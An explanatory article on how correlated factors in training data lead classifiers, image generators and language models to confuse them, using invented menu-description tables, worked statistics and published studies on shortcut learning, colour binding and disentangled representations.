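# Disentangling Correlated Factors in Training Data: Why Models Fail to Separate Them and What Helps

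## What does it mean for a model to fail to separate two factors?

Machine learning models learn, in large part, which properties of their training examples tend to occur together. A *factor* is a property that could vary on its own, such as the colour of a fruit, the tone of a text or the background of a photograph. Two factors are *correlated* in a dataset when their values occur together more or less often than they would if the factors were independent. If the correlation is strong enough, a model may learn the two factors as one. Researchers find the resulting errors in classifiers, image generators and language models, and study them under names including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and disentanglement.

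*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of body height and foot length. Tall people tend to have long feet, but anyone can picture a tall person with small feet. A model trained only on photographs of ordinary people has less information, and might well learn a single quantity, "size", instead of two. The link between the two is fairly loose. *Stature estimation from footprint measurements in Bangladeshi adults* (Asadujjaman, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) compared height with several footprint measurements and found that the highest correlation was 0.587 among men and 0.506 among women, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

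Cut each factor down to two values and there are four kinds of person. Here is an invented sample of 100:

| | Large feet | Small feet |
|---|---|---|
| **Tall** | 40 | 10 |
| **Short** | 10 | 40 |

The two cells with 40 people form the diagonal, where height and feet go together as usual. The two cells with 10 hold the *off-diagonal examples*, the people who break the pairing. The phi coefficient is a common measure of how strongly the two factors in such a table are correlated. *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to objects in photographs. It equals the product of the diagonal counts minus the product of the off-diagonal counts, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. For the invented sample, this is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6. It would be 0 with 25 people in every cell,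 and 1 with nobody off the diagonal.

The off-diagonal cells matter out of proportion to their size, because a rule about height and a rule about feet give different answers only there. The same grid fits dishes (healthy or not, vividly described or not) and birds. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, contains pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 and 1,057 images in the two diagonal cells, where bird and background match, and 184 and 56 in the other two, which gives a phi of about 0.87.

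### How models fail

The most familiar failure is a classifier that relies on the wrong factor. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) repeat the standard example. People mostly photograph camels in deserts and cows on pasture, so a classifier trained on their pictures can rely on the colour of the ground and label a cow on sand as a camel. The paper also describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Each hospital places the token in a slightly different position, which helped predict how common the disease was there.

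We can detect this failure by testing a classifier on examples where the two factors don't appear in their usual combination. *UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers on texts that contain a suspected cue but don't have the label that usually accompanies it, and checks whether the classifier gives that label more often than when the cue is absent. The problem also occurs outside classification. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents that can call external tools learn to associate a tool with a cue that is irrelevant to whether the task needs it.

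The failure is different in a generator, which cannot change one factor and leave the other alone. Advertisers nearly always set watches to 10:10, and image generators tend to draw clocks at that time too. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current image models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the images, and all three showed 10:10 in 21%. When the prompt gave no time, all three showed 10:10 in 69%. Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every requested time, while Flux.2 Max drew every clock at 10:10 whether the prompt gave digits or described the hands in words. Older models did worse. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested four and found both hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of clocks.

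A model fails to separate two factors when changing one property in its output also changes another that should have stayed fixed. This link is called *coupling*. For example, when a model turns the vase in a picture into a clock, it also sets the clock to a particular time. In six images from Cazzaniga's pilot run, the model printed the requested time on the dial as text but left the hands at 10:10. Advertising photographs in the training data are a plausible cause, but the experiment does not test this.

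The remaining failure is in the model's *representation*, the set of numbers inside the network that encode an input. A representation is *disentangled* if each factor has its own part. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) defines such a part as one that changes only when its own attribute changes. A representation is *entangled* if the part that encodes one factor also changes when another factor changes.

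Träuble and colleagues deliberately produced entanglement by training generative models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes in which object size and viewing angle rose together. The models compress each image into a short code, whose coordinates are called *latent variables*, and rebuild the image from it. In the model the researchers examined most closely, two latent variables each encoded a mixture of size and angle. One encoded the two rising together, and the other encoded small departures from that pattern. On a score of how hard two factors are to tell apart in the code, size and angle averaged 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. When size and angle varied independently in training, their score fell to 0.08.

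### One failure without the others

These three failures are distinct, and a classifier that goes by the background may still tell bird from background internally. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on a version of Waterbirds with no off-diagonal images. The network then got 38.4% right on the worst of the four cells. But when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, about as good as one trained on balanced data (94.7%). It already had the information about the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

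Kirichenko and colleagues saw a pattern similar to the bird result in networks with no earlier training, so it can occur without features left over from ImageNet. Their images had a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture below. When the two halves were perfectly correlated, the network scored 0% on the worst group. Yet a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's representations, recovered the lower picture with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing. The perfect correlation reduced the probe's accuracy more when the lower picture was a car or truck.

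Probes need care because they are trained classifiers and can rely on the same correlations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often reach high accuracy on a concept while relying heavily on something that is only correlated with it. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this to the usual linear probe's bias towards directions in which the representations vary a lot, whether or not those directions carry the intended factor. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their probe on data with all four groups equally represented, which removes the most obvious shortcut.

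A model can also produce correct output from a mixed representation. Träuble and colleagues' model, which tangled size and angle, could still rebuild images whose combination of the two had never occurred in training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. It compares two small networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from conventional training. The individual neurons in the evolved network were orderly, while the conventional network had split single concepts into pieces and mixed the pieces with unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues worry that an image generator could have the same problem, so that the neurons that change hair colour also change the foliage behind the person. Their networks draw only one picture each, so this remains a hypothesis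 for large models.

Clean separation at one point in a network also does not guarantee good output. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw a blurry spot, giving it the spot's horizontal and vertical positions as separate, already disentangled inputs. The training set included every horizontal and every vertical position, but no spots in the middle of the image. The network's later layers mixed the two coordinates again. When given a position in the middle, it drew several spots at once, overlaying memorized images that each matched one of the two coordinates.

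### Where correlations come from

Sometimes one factor causes the other. In Bell and Wang's example, a long drought ruins the harvest, so dry years and poor yields occur together.

Two factors can also be correlated because something else causes both. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range and night-time light vary together, although lighting the beach would not change the tide. Sex is partly responsible for the correlation between height and foot length in the same way. When Asadujjaman and colleagues pooled men and women, the best correlation rose to 0.792, well above the figure for either sex alone. The men averaged 168.6 cm with footprints of about 23.8 cm, and the women 155.3 cm with footprints of about 21.9 cm, so combining the groups stretches the cloud of points along the diagonal. Sex does not explain all of the correlation, since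 a weaker one remains within each group.

Other correlations come from how someone collected the examples. Photos of cows often include meadows because photographers find cows there, although a meadow isn't part of what makes an animal a cow. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the problem to this kind of selection, including datasets in which some groups far outnumber others. It also lists sampling noise as a cause. In a small enough sample, almost anything can correlate with the phase of the moon. Bell and Wang illustrate this with air quality, where the correlation disappears in a new sample.

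A less obvious source is what people leave unsaid. Writers seldom mention what everyone knows. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) points out that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe", and that "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", so text alone suggests that bananas are more often green than yellow. Models that also receive images handle colours well, because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse. They do badly with other things that captions omit, such as counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, express a spatial relation. A larger collection would not help much, because people would still leave out the same things. Changing the instructions given to annotators does help, since some instructions produced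 two to three times as many mentions of counts and positions as others for the same photographs.

### When coupling is the right answer

Using a correlation is not in itself a mistake. For an investigator who has a footprint but no suspect, foot length is a good guide to the person's height. Most of the studies reviewed in *Forensic stature estimation* (García-Mora, Regife-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) report significant correlations, from about 0.6 to 0.88. A model that did not infer height from feet would be worse at this job. Separating correlated factors can also make a generative model fit its data less well. Träuble and colleagues prove that, for a common type of generative model, the best possible fit to correlated data requires entanglement.

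Zhang and colleagues regard the link between "teeth" and "smile" in face pictures as harmless, and the one between "cat" and "couch" as unwanted. Statisticians traditionally call a correlation spurious if it is not causal. By that definition, the correlation between the brightness of the night and the tide is spurious, even though it might predict the tide quite well. Machine learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined, 12 relied on causation, while 126 relied on whether the correlation generalises to new data. Others relied on relevance, harm or what a human would do. The sense based on generalisation is the most useful here. In this sense, a *spurious correlation* holds in the training data but not in the situations where the model will be used. The table of counts alone cannot show whether a correlation is spurious, because that depends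 on how the model will be used.

Separating factors therefore starts to matter when conditions change. Asadujjaman and colleagues' formula for men and women together estimates that a person whose footprint measures 23 cm from heel to second toe is 162.6 cm tall. Their formula for women gives 158.9 cm, and their formula for men gives 166.6 cm. The pooled formula is a sensible compromise in a mixed population, but in a population of only women it would overestimate the height of a person with this footprint by almost 4 cm.

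Control is another reason to want a model to separate two factors, and it applies when their correlation is stable too. A user who asks for an image of a watch at 2:35 wants it to show that time, even if watch advertisements keep showing 10:10.

Failing to separate two factors can also make decisions unfair. If one factor is a protected attribute such as sex, a decision based on the other can depend on that attribute without anyone noticing. Träuble and colleagues scored how far predictions of one factor depend on the other, and the score rose with the strength of the correlation in the training data. Higher accuracy does not make the decision fair, since it may come from exactly the information that the decision ought to ignore.

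## What happens when a model learns from descriptions of food?

Take an invented collection of 1,000 menu descriptions. Half of the dishes are healthy and half are indulgent. Some descriptions are plain ("steamed broccoli") and others are vivid ("golden chicken with crackling, buttery skin"). Anyone could write a mouth-watering description of broccoli, so health and style are separate factors, but in this collection hardly anyone has:

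| Invented menu descriptions | Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy** | 480 | 20 |
| **Indulgent** | 20 | 480 |

The phi coefficient is (480 × 480 − 20 × 20) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 0.92, slightly higher than for Waterbirds. The chance that a healthy dish has a plain description is 480 / 500 = 0.96. *ReactBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, uses the same kind of fraction on real data to find an object's typical attributes, such as its usual colour, before replacing them with rare ones.

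Suppose a language model learns to write descriptions from this collection alone, using prompts that specify how healthy the dish is, the style of the description, or both. If someone asks it for a healthy dish and the model reproduces the frequencies in its data, it will write a plain description 96 times out of 100. That's reasonable, because the user didn't specify a style.

If the user asks for a vivid description of a healthy dish, the 0.96 should no longer matter, but the model has only 20 such examples, or 2% of the collection. If it trains on 50 random descriptions at a time, each batch will contain about one of the 20. This may be enough for the model to learn that healthy food can be described vividly, but if 15 of the 20 are salads, it may not learn much about making a lentil soup sound exciting. The pressure to learn is also weak, because a model that ignored the word "vivid"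 whenever the prompt also contained "healthy" would go wrong on only 20 descriptions out of 1,000.

Removing the 40 off-diagonal examples raises phi only from 0.92 to 1, but it removes all 20 vivid healthy descriptions. A model trained on the remaining 960 descriptions could respond to the request with a plain healthy description, a vivid indulgent one, something in between, or the vivid healthy one the user wanted. All four behaviors fit the training data perfectly, so which one the model learns depends on something else, such as its design or earlier training. A large language model has probably been trained on many vivid descriptions of vegetables, so it would be more likely to produce what the user wanted than a model trained only on this table.

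### Real menus

The pattern exists on real menus, although it is much looser. *Reading Between the Menu Lines* (Turnwald, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2017) examined menus from the 100 top-selling American restaurant chains, limited to the 26 casual-dining chains whose menus had a healthy section. These menus listed 262 healthy items and 2,286 standard ones. The researchers sorted the descriptive words into 22 themes without knowing which section each word came from, then compared how often the themes occurred in each section.

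Ten themes were significantly more common in the standard descriptions and seven in the healthy ones. The other five showed no significant difference. Some of the results:

| Theme | Example words | Healthy items (% of words) | Standard items (% of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting | crazy, spellbinding | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Texture | crispy, velvety | 1.02 | 1.98 |
| Taste | tangy, delicious | 0.75 | 1.13 |
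| Indulgent | succulent, decadent | 2.21 | 3.01 |
| Simple | plain, mild | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Deprivation | low-fat, sugar-free | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Nutritious | wholesome, healthy | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The two sections differ most in their words about health, so a model trained on these menus would have little trouble learning that "wholesome" belongs to the healthy section. The difference in indulgent words is smaller and depends on whether they are counted as a share of all words or per dish. Healthy descriptions were longer, with about 22 words per item compared with 17, and multiplying these lengths by the percentages gives about one indulgent word for every two dishes in both sections. Exciting words still differ when counted per dish, at about 4 per 100 healthy dishes and 9 per 100 standard ones, and a smaller gap in words about texture also remains.

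Recipes show a similar tendency. Chicago Booth's *Getting Emotional Could Promote Healthy Eating* describes an analysis of 1,000 recipe descriptions from the website Allrecipes, half tagged "dinner" and half tagged "healthy". The dinner descriptions contained more emotional words. One for sesame chicken included the phrase "prepare to become ADDICTED", while a healthy one described refried beans with hardly any fat. The "dinner" tag is only a rough stand-in for less healthy food, though.

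This pattern comes from how people describe vegetables. "Healthy foods can be indulgent and tasty," Turnwald told Stanford News (2017), adding that people don't usually describe them that way. Some menus in the study did, with dishes such as "cherry chipotle glazed salmon" in the healthy section. Stanford Magazine's *Your New Indulgence* (2017) describes how Stanford researchers also produced off-diagonal examples on purpose, by changing the label on a vegetable dish in a university dining hall from day to day. Zucchini might be labeled "zucchini", "lighter-choice zucchini" or "slow-roasted caramelized zucchini bites". Diners were far more likely to load up on vegetables with an indulgent label.

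### The yellow strawberry

The prompts so far have named the factors that matter, but real captions often leave them out. Most people who photograph a strawberry write "strawberry", not "red strawberry". In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) asked PixArt-α, an image generator from 2023, for a yellow strawberry and got a red one. They suspected that missing colour words were partly responsible, and tested the idea on a simpler case.

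They trained small image generators on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, with 1,000 pictures of each, and then asked for a blue triangle. Triangles and redness are correlated in this training set, with a phi of 0.5, and the blue triangle's cell is empty. Even so, when every caption named both the shape and the colour, the model drew the blue triangle correctly. The blue circles had shown it that colour can change while shape stays the same. (The food table without its 40 exceptions would be a harder case, because it has only two filled cells and nothing that plays the role of the blue circles.)

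Then Park and colleagues masked the word "red" in some of the captions for red triangles but left the pictures unchanged. As the share of masked captions rose, the model took longer to learn to draw blue triangles, and its attempts shifted from blue to purple and finally to red. When they masked every such caption, the model drew red triangles even though the prompt included the word "blue", because it had learned to associate "triangle" with the color red as well as with the shape.

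A simple formula describes the shift. Let z₁ be the colour of the picture, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and z₂ its shape, from 0 for a circle to 1 for a triangle. Training on captions of which α percent are masked then pushes the response to "blue triangle" towards the lowest value of

L = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

where s is a constant that Park and colleagues set to 0.01. Both squares are zero when z₂ = 1 and z₁ = 1 − 0.01α. So the model always draws a triangle, but with half the captions masked, z₁ is 0.5 and the triangle is purple. With all of them masked, z₁ is 0 and it is red. Park and colleagues assumed that the target moves in a straight line with the share of masked captions, so the formula summarises the result rather than explaining it.

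The experiment shows that missing words can cause this failure, but it doesn't prove that they caused the red strawberry. PixArt-α's training data probably also contained very few yellow strawberries, and Park and colleagues did not retrain the model with better captions.

### Concept signal and hidden capabilities

Another experiment in the same paper asks how fast a model learns each factor. Park and colleagues define the *concept signal* of a factor as

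σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here z is the list of factor values, such as colour and size, and G is the process that turns those values into a picture. The concept signal is how much the picture changes when factor i changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Colour has a strong signal when it switches from bright red to bright blue, because the pixels change a lot, and a weaker one when it switches between two greyish shades.

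To test whether this matters, they trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. They varied the strength of the colour signal by moving the two colours closer together or further apart, and did the same with the two sizes. In one example, red and blue differ by 0.8 in both the red and the blue channel when the signal is strong and by 0.2 when it is weak, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger a factor's signal, the fewer training steps the model needed to get that factor right in the new combination.

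The signals also affected what the model drew before it had learned to combine the factors. During this phase, which Park and colleagues call *concept memorization*, it drew one of the combinations it already knew. When asked for a small blue circle, it tended towards a large blue one if colour had the stronger signal and a small red one if size did. Later in training, the output turned towards the right combination, often quite suddenly.

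If text works the same way, which these experiments didn't test, style might have a stronger signal than health in the food table. Making a description vivid can change nearly every word, while making a dish less healthy may only require adding the word "buttered".

To examine the model around that turn, Park and colleagues saved copies of it during training and tried three ways of getting them to generate small blue circles. The first was an ordinary prompt. The second was *overprompting*, which means asking for a more intense blue than any in the training data. The third was to change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network, adding some of the direction for "blue" and subtracting some of the direction for "large".

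With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others failed. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. By then the model had a *hidden capability*, meaning that it could vary colour and size separately but ordinary prompts didn't yet make it do so. None of the methods worked before about 6,000 steps, so the other two weren't just forcing the model to produce a blue circle it hadn't learned to draw.

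The earlier copies seem to have lacked the link from the prompt to the ability. Park and colleagues put the finished network's prompt-processing part into these copies. In runs that eventually learned to respond to ordinary prompts, the copies then drew the right circles from about the stage when the special methods started to work.

The same thing happened when they masked half of the colour words for red triangles. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

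The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities. A model that had to combine "female" with "with hat" produced women without hats, even after two million training steps, but changing its internal representation made it add the hats. So a generator that fails on a prompt may still have separated the two factors, much like the bird classifier that relied on the background although it had the information about the bird.

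This evidence has limits. Park and colleagues gave the special methods several attempts, testing five intensities of blue for overprompting and reporting the best result. They also had to know in advance which factor to push and in which direction. Most of the experiments used tiny pictures of coloured shapes, so it remains unclear how often large models have such hidden capabilities.

### The purple lemon

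A strong link between a fruit and its colour can also cause a different mistake. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a text matches an image. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed it photographs of fruit and vegetables on a white background and asked it to complete a sentence about the colour of one of them, choosing from red, yellow, purple, green and orange.

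CLIP named the object's colour correctly 92.9% of the time when the picture showed a single object. Yamada and colleagues then tested it on 494 images of two different objects side by side, such as a lemon and an eggplant. Accuracy fell to 1.1%, far below the 20% that random guessing would give. In 93.2% of cases, CLIP gave the colour of the other object, calling the lemon purple and the eggplant yellow.

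This is odd, because a model that used only the association between lemons and yellow, without the picture, would have done well. Yamada and colleagues attribute the result to CLIP treating the image and the text each as a bag of concepts, without tracking which colour belongs to which object. The image contains a lemon, yellow, an eggplant and purple. The word "lemon" is so closely linked to yellow that it already covers both the lemon and its colour. Adding "yellow" to the text gains little, while adding "purple" accounts for some of the eggplant. So "purple lemon" matches the whole image better than "yellow lemon".

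If that's right, the mistake should become less systematic when the objects have unusual colours. The word "lemon" does not cover the redness of a red lemon, so both colours in the picture are left over and CLIP should no longer favour the wrong one. Yamada and colleagues tested this with generated images of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours. CLIP gave the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time, which is close to an even split. Generated images can be strange in other ways, but the researchers saw a similar pattern when they recoloured the original photographs.

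CLIP doesn't attach colours to objects. That alone would make its answers random, but the correlation between fruit and colour makes them almost always wrong.

Larger versions of CLIP's image network did about as badly. The training method seemed to matter more than size. CLIP learns by matching whole images to whole captions. OFA, which learns only by generating its output piece by piece, gave the right colour 85.5% of the time in the two-object test and the other object's colour 7.8% of the time. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

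Yamada and colleagues also tried to fix CLIP by adding a network that could combine image and text more closely, and training it on questions about photographs. In the version that left CLIP unchanged, accuracy on naturally coloured pairs rose from 1.1% to 35.2%. But accuracy on unnaturally coloured pairs fell from 43.6% to 21.6%, and the model usually named a colour that wasn't in the picture. The researchers suspect that the extra training mostly taught it which colours objects usually have. This is the same mistake as in the strawberry example, and the opposite of the one CLIP made originally. A test using only naturally coloured pairs would have shown the improvement and missed the decline.

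### Unusual colours in 2025 and 2026

PixArt-α and CLIP are old models, and a single object in an unusual colour is now one of the easier things to generate. To build a test set, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used image models to generate pictures of animals and then edit them. Of the edits that changed an animal's colour, 120 of 135 were usable (88.9%), compared with 110 of 302 (36.4%) for edits that changed a count, such as the number of legs. Some images were rejected only because they were ambiguous or of poor quality, so these figures understate how often the models followed the instruction.

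*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), which used human judges, also found that colours were relatively easy for image models. Four of five open models put the requested colours on the right objects in 93% to 97% of cases, while the fifth, the older Stable Diffusion XL, did so in 40%. When the prompt asked for the opposite of a normal relation between things, none of the five succeeded more than 7% of the time.

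Models are still worse at colouring fruit than furniture. In *GenColorBench*, Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on more than 44,000 prompts with over 400 colours. The models did best on clothes, vehicles and household objects, which come in many colours, and much worse on animals, fruit and vegetables. Butt and colleagues connect this to the colour words in LAION's captions, where black, grey and brown are common and vivid colours are rarer. They compared the captions with the models' output but did not change the training data, so their explanation is plausible but still needs a test like Park and colleagues' masking experiment.

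*GenColorBench* and the test by Hayes and colleagues measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Even the best model got fewer than half of the colours right on the basic task in *GenColorBench*, compared with 93% to 97% in the other test. But Butt and colleagues measured the pixels in *GenColorBench*, and the prompts included shades such as "moderate purplish pink", so an unmistakably pink banana could still fail for being the wrong shade.

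Models still often get colours wrong when a prompt names several objects. *Color Bind* (Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) left out things like bananas, so its results show how well models attach colours to objects that have no typical colour. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 61% of colours right with one object, but only 26% with two objects in very different colours. When either of the two requested colours counted as correct for each object, the 26% rose to 50%, so many of the errors came from colours that had leaked or swapped between objects. The newer FLUX model dropped only from 56% with one object to 49% with two. The decline continues with more objects. In *SANEval* (2026), Google's Nano Banana scored 0.67 for colour with one object in the prompt and 0.39 with more than ten.

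Models still do somewhat worse on unusual combinations in general. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together and, for each, a similar pair that often does. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. A model that could only reproduce familiar pairs would score far lower on the rare ones.

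Lei and colleagues also tested whether naming an object leads a model to show its usual appearance, as "strawberry" seems to lead to red. They took prompts about worlds with altered natural laws and replaced the names of the key objects or attributes with descriptions. All ten models improved, but most only slightly. FLUX.2-dev improved the most, from 0.42 to 0.51. So names do seem to add some unwanted associations, but avoiding them solved only a small part of the problem.

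### Umami and salt

Food factors can also be correlated in what people cook. FlavorGraph represents each ingredient as an *embedding*, a list of 300 numbers learned from about a million recipes and from data on flavour compounds. Ingredients with similar uses or chemistry therefore tend to be close together. In *Epicure*, Radzikowski and Chen (2026) merged FlavorGraph's 6,653 messy entries into 1,032 ingredients and looked for directions in the embeddings that correspond to tastes.

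A language model graded the umami (savouriness) of every ingredient from "none" to "very high". The umami direction runs from the average embedding of the lowest group to the average embedding of the highest, and the salty direction is defined in the same way. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For umami and salty it was 0.60, so moving an ingredient one unit along the umami direction also moves it 0.6 units along the salty one. Sweet and umami pointed partly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.45, while sour and bitter were almost independent, at 0.01.

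Saltiness and umami are probably correlated because foods such as soy sauce, miso and aged cheese are high in both. FlavorGraph's chemical data contain no sodium, so Radzikowski and Chen conclude that the salty direction comes from the recipes.

The 0.60 doesn't prove that the embeddings have entangled the two tastes, because the method could produce such a number even if they hadn't. Suppose we had a perfectly disentangled representation of the 1,000 descriptions in the invented food table, with one coordinate for health (1 if healthy, 0 if indulgent) and another for plainness (1 if plain, 0 if vivid). The average healthy description is at (1, 0.96) and the average indulgent one at (0, 0.04), so the "health direction" is (1, 0.92). By the same calculation, the "plainness direction" is (0.92, 1). Their cosine is (0.92 + 0.92) / (1 + 0.92²), or about 0.997. The two directions are nearly identical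 even though the representation keeps the factors separate, because the averages reflect the correlation between the factors in the examples.

A better clue comes from removing what the other four taste directions can predict. When Radzikowski and Chen did this, the correlation between an ingredient's position along the umami direction and its umami grade fell from 0.50 to 0.15. For sweetness, the correlation fell only from 0.39 to 0.28. So some information about umami is separate from saltiness, but not much. A language model assigned the grades, though, and it may tend to rate salty food as savoury. Laboratory measurements give weaker support, since the umami direction had a correlation of only 0.24 with glutamic acid, the main compound behind the taste.

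FlavorGraph also mixes two sources of information. Ingredients can be close because cooks combine them or because they share flavour compounds. Radzikowski and Chen (2026), in a second paper titled *Epicure*, tried to separate these sources. They trained three new sets of embeddings on 4.1 million recipes in several languages, one from ingredients that occur together, one from shared compounds, and one from both. The separation could only be partial because just 523 of the 1,790 ingredients had usable compound data, and the others could enter the chemical version only through their recipe links to those 523.

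## Why can the training data fail to say which factor is which?

If we remove the 40 exceptions from the invented menu descriptions, every healthy dish has a plain description and every indulgent dish has a vivid one. Suppose the healthy dishes sell six fewer portions a night than the average dish, and the indulgent ones sell six more. We can't tell from this data whether the food or the wording causes the difference.

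A simple model gives each factor a weight:

sales above or below average = a × h + b × p

Here h is +1 for a healthy dish and −1 for an indulgent one, and p is +1 for a plain description and −1 for a vivid one. In this table h and p are always equal, so the formula shrinks to (a + b) × h. Any two weights that add up to −6 fit every dish equally well:

| a (health) | b (plainness) | What it would mean | Prediction for a vivid healthy dish |
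|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | Healthy food puts diners off | −6 |
| 0 | −6 | Plain wording puts diners off | +6 |
| −3 | −3 | Both do, equally | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | Diners like healthy food but strongly dislike plain wording | +14 |

A million more dishes of the same two kinds would measure the −6 more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how to divide it between the two factors. Statisticians call such weights *non-identifiable*, meaning that more than one answer would fit even unlimited data of this kind. Labels don't help either, since this table already has them for both factors. As with the model that wrote descriptions, something other than the data determines which answer a network learns.

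### The value of 40 exceptions

Now we put the 20 vivid healthy dishes and the 20 plain indulgent ones back. Their h and p have opposite signs, so their sales depend on a − b. These 40 exceptions measure only the difference between the weights, while the 960 ordinary dishes measure only the sum. We need both to find a, which is half the sum plus half the difference.

Sales also vary for other reasons. If this random variation has variance σ² for each dish, the estimate of a has variance

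(σ² / 4) × (1/960 + 1/40) ≈ 0.0065σ²

With 250 dishes in each of the four cells, the variance would be (σ² / 4) × (1/500 + 1/500) = 0.001σ², so the correlation makes it about 6.5 times larger.

This ratio is the *variance inflation factor*, or VIF. SSCC's *No Multicollinearity*, a statistics guide from the University of Wisconsin, gives the general formula, which for two factors with correlation r is

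VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate, grows by the square root of the VIF. For tables of 1,000 dishes with equal totals, this gives:

| Correlation r | Off-diagonal dishes | VIF | Standard error, compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.92 | 40 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

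At a correlation of 0.99, we would need about 50,000 dishes to learn as much about *a* as we would from 1,000 balanced ones. But if the correlation were exactly 1, no number of dishes would be enough.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small cells. In the sum 1/960 + 1/40, the 40 exceptions account for 96% of the total. Collecting another 960 ordinary dishes would reduce the variance by only 2%, while another 40 exceptions would reduce it by 48%. Someone with a limited budget should therefore collect more exceptions, such as vivid descriptions of lentils, rather than more ordinary examples like steamed broccoli.

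A high VIF can produce estimates that look contradictory. The University of Notre Dame course notes *Multicollinearity* give an example in which two predictors have a correlation of 0.95. They are almost equally correlated with the outcome, at 0.24 and 0.25, but their estimated effects are very different. Neither effect is statistically significant on its own, although the two are jointly significant. The small sample makes the problem worse.

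The model's prediction of average sales has a variance of σ²/960 for ordinary dishes and σ²/40 for the exceptions, which is 24 times as much. A test set with the same proportions as the training set can easily fail to reveal this problem, because 96% of its dishes are ordinary.

The calculation also assumes that the effects add up. If they do, we can work out the fourth cell from the other three. Park and colleagues' generator was in a similar position when it drew blue triangles after training on the other three combinations. But if vivid wording helps healthy dishes more than indulgent ones, we need examples of healthy dishes with vivid wording to measure how much more.

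### Learning without labels

In the examples so far, someone has labeled which dishes are healthy and which descriptions are vivid. Many generative models are trained without such labels and have to infer the factors from the data alone. This is harder, and it can fail even when the factors are uncorrelated.

Imagine pictures of strawberries that vary in size (z₁) and redness (z₂). The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. If we plot the strawberries by size and redness, they form a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

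u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The cloud looks the same from the new axes because the probability density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre, which rotation doesn't change. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. A model that uses them as its latent variables can convert them back to size and redness internally and draw the same strawberries with the same probabilities, even though raising u₁ makes a strawberry both larger and redder. Collecting more pictures therefore can't show which of the two models is right.

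Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem isn't limited to Gaussians. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that the new coordinates have the same distribution as the originals, yet each depends on every original factor. We can build such a recoding by stretching each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotating, and then undoing the stretch. Suppose size and redness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a strawberry starts at 0.5 on both. Raising only its size to 0.9 moves both new coordinates from 0.5 to about 0.82.

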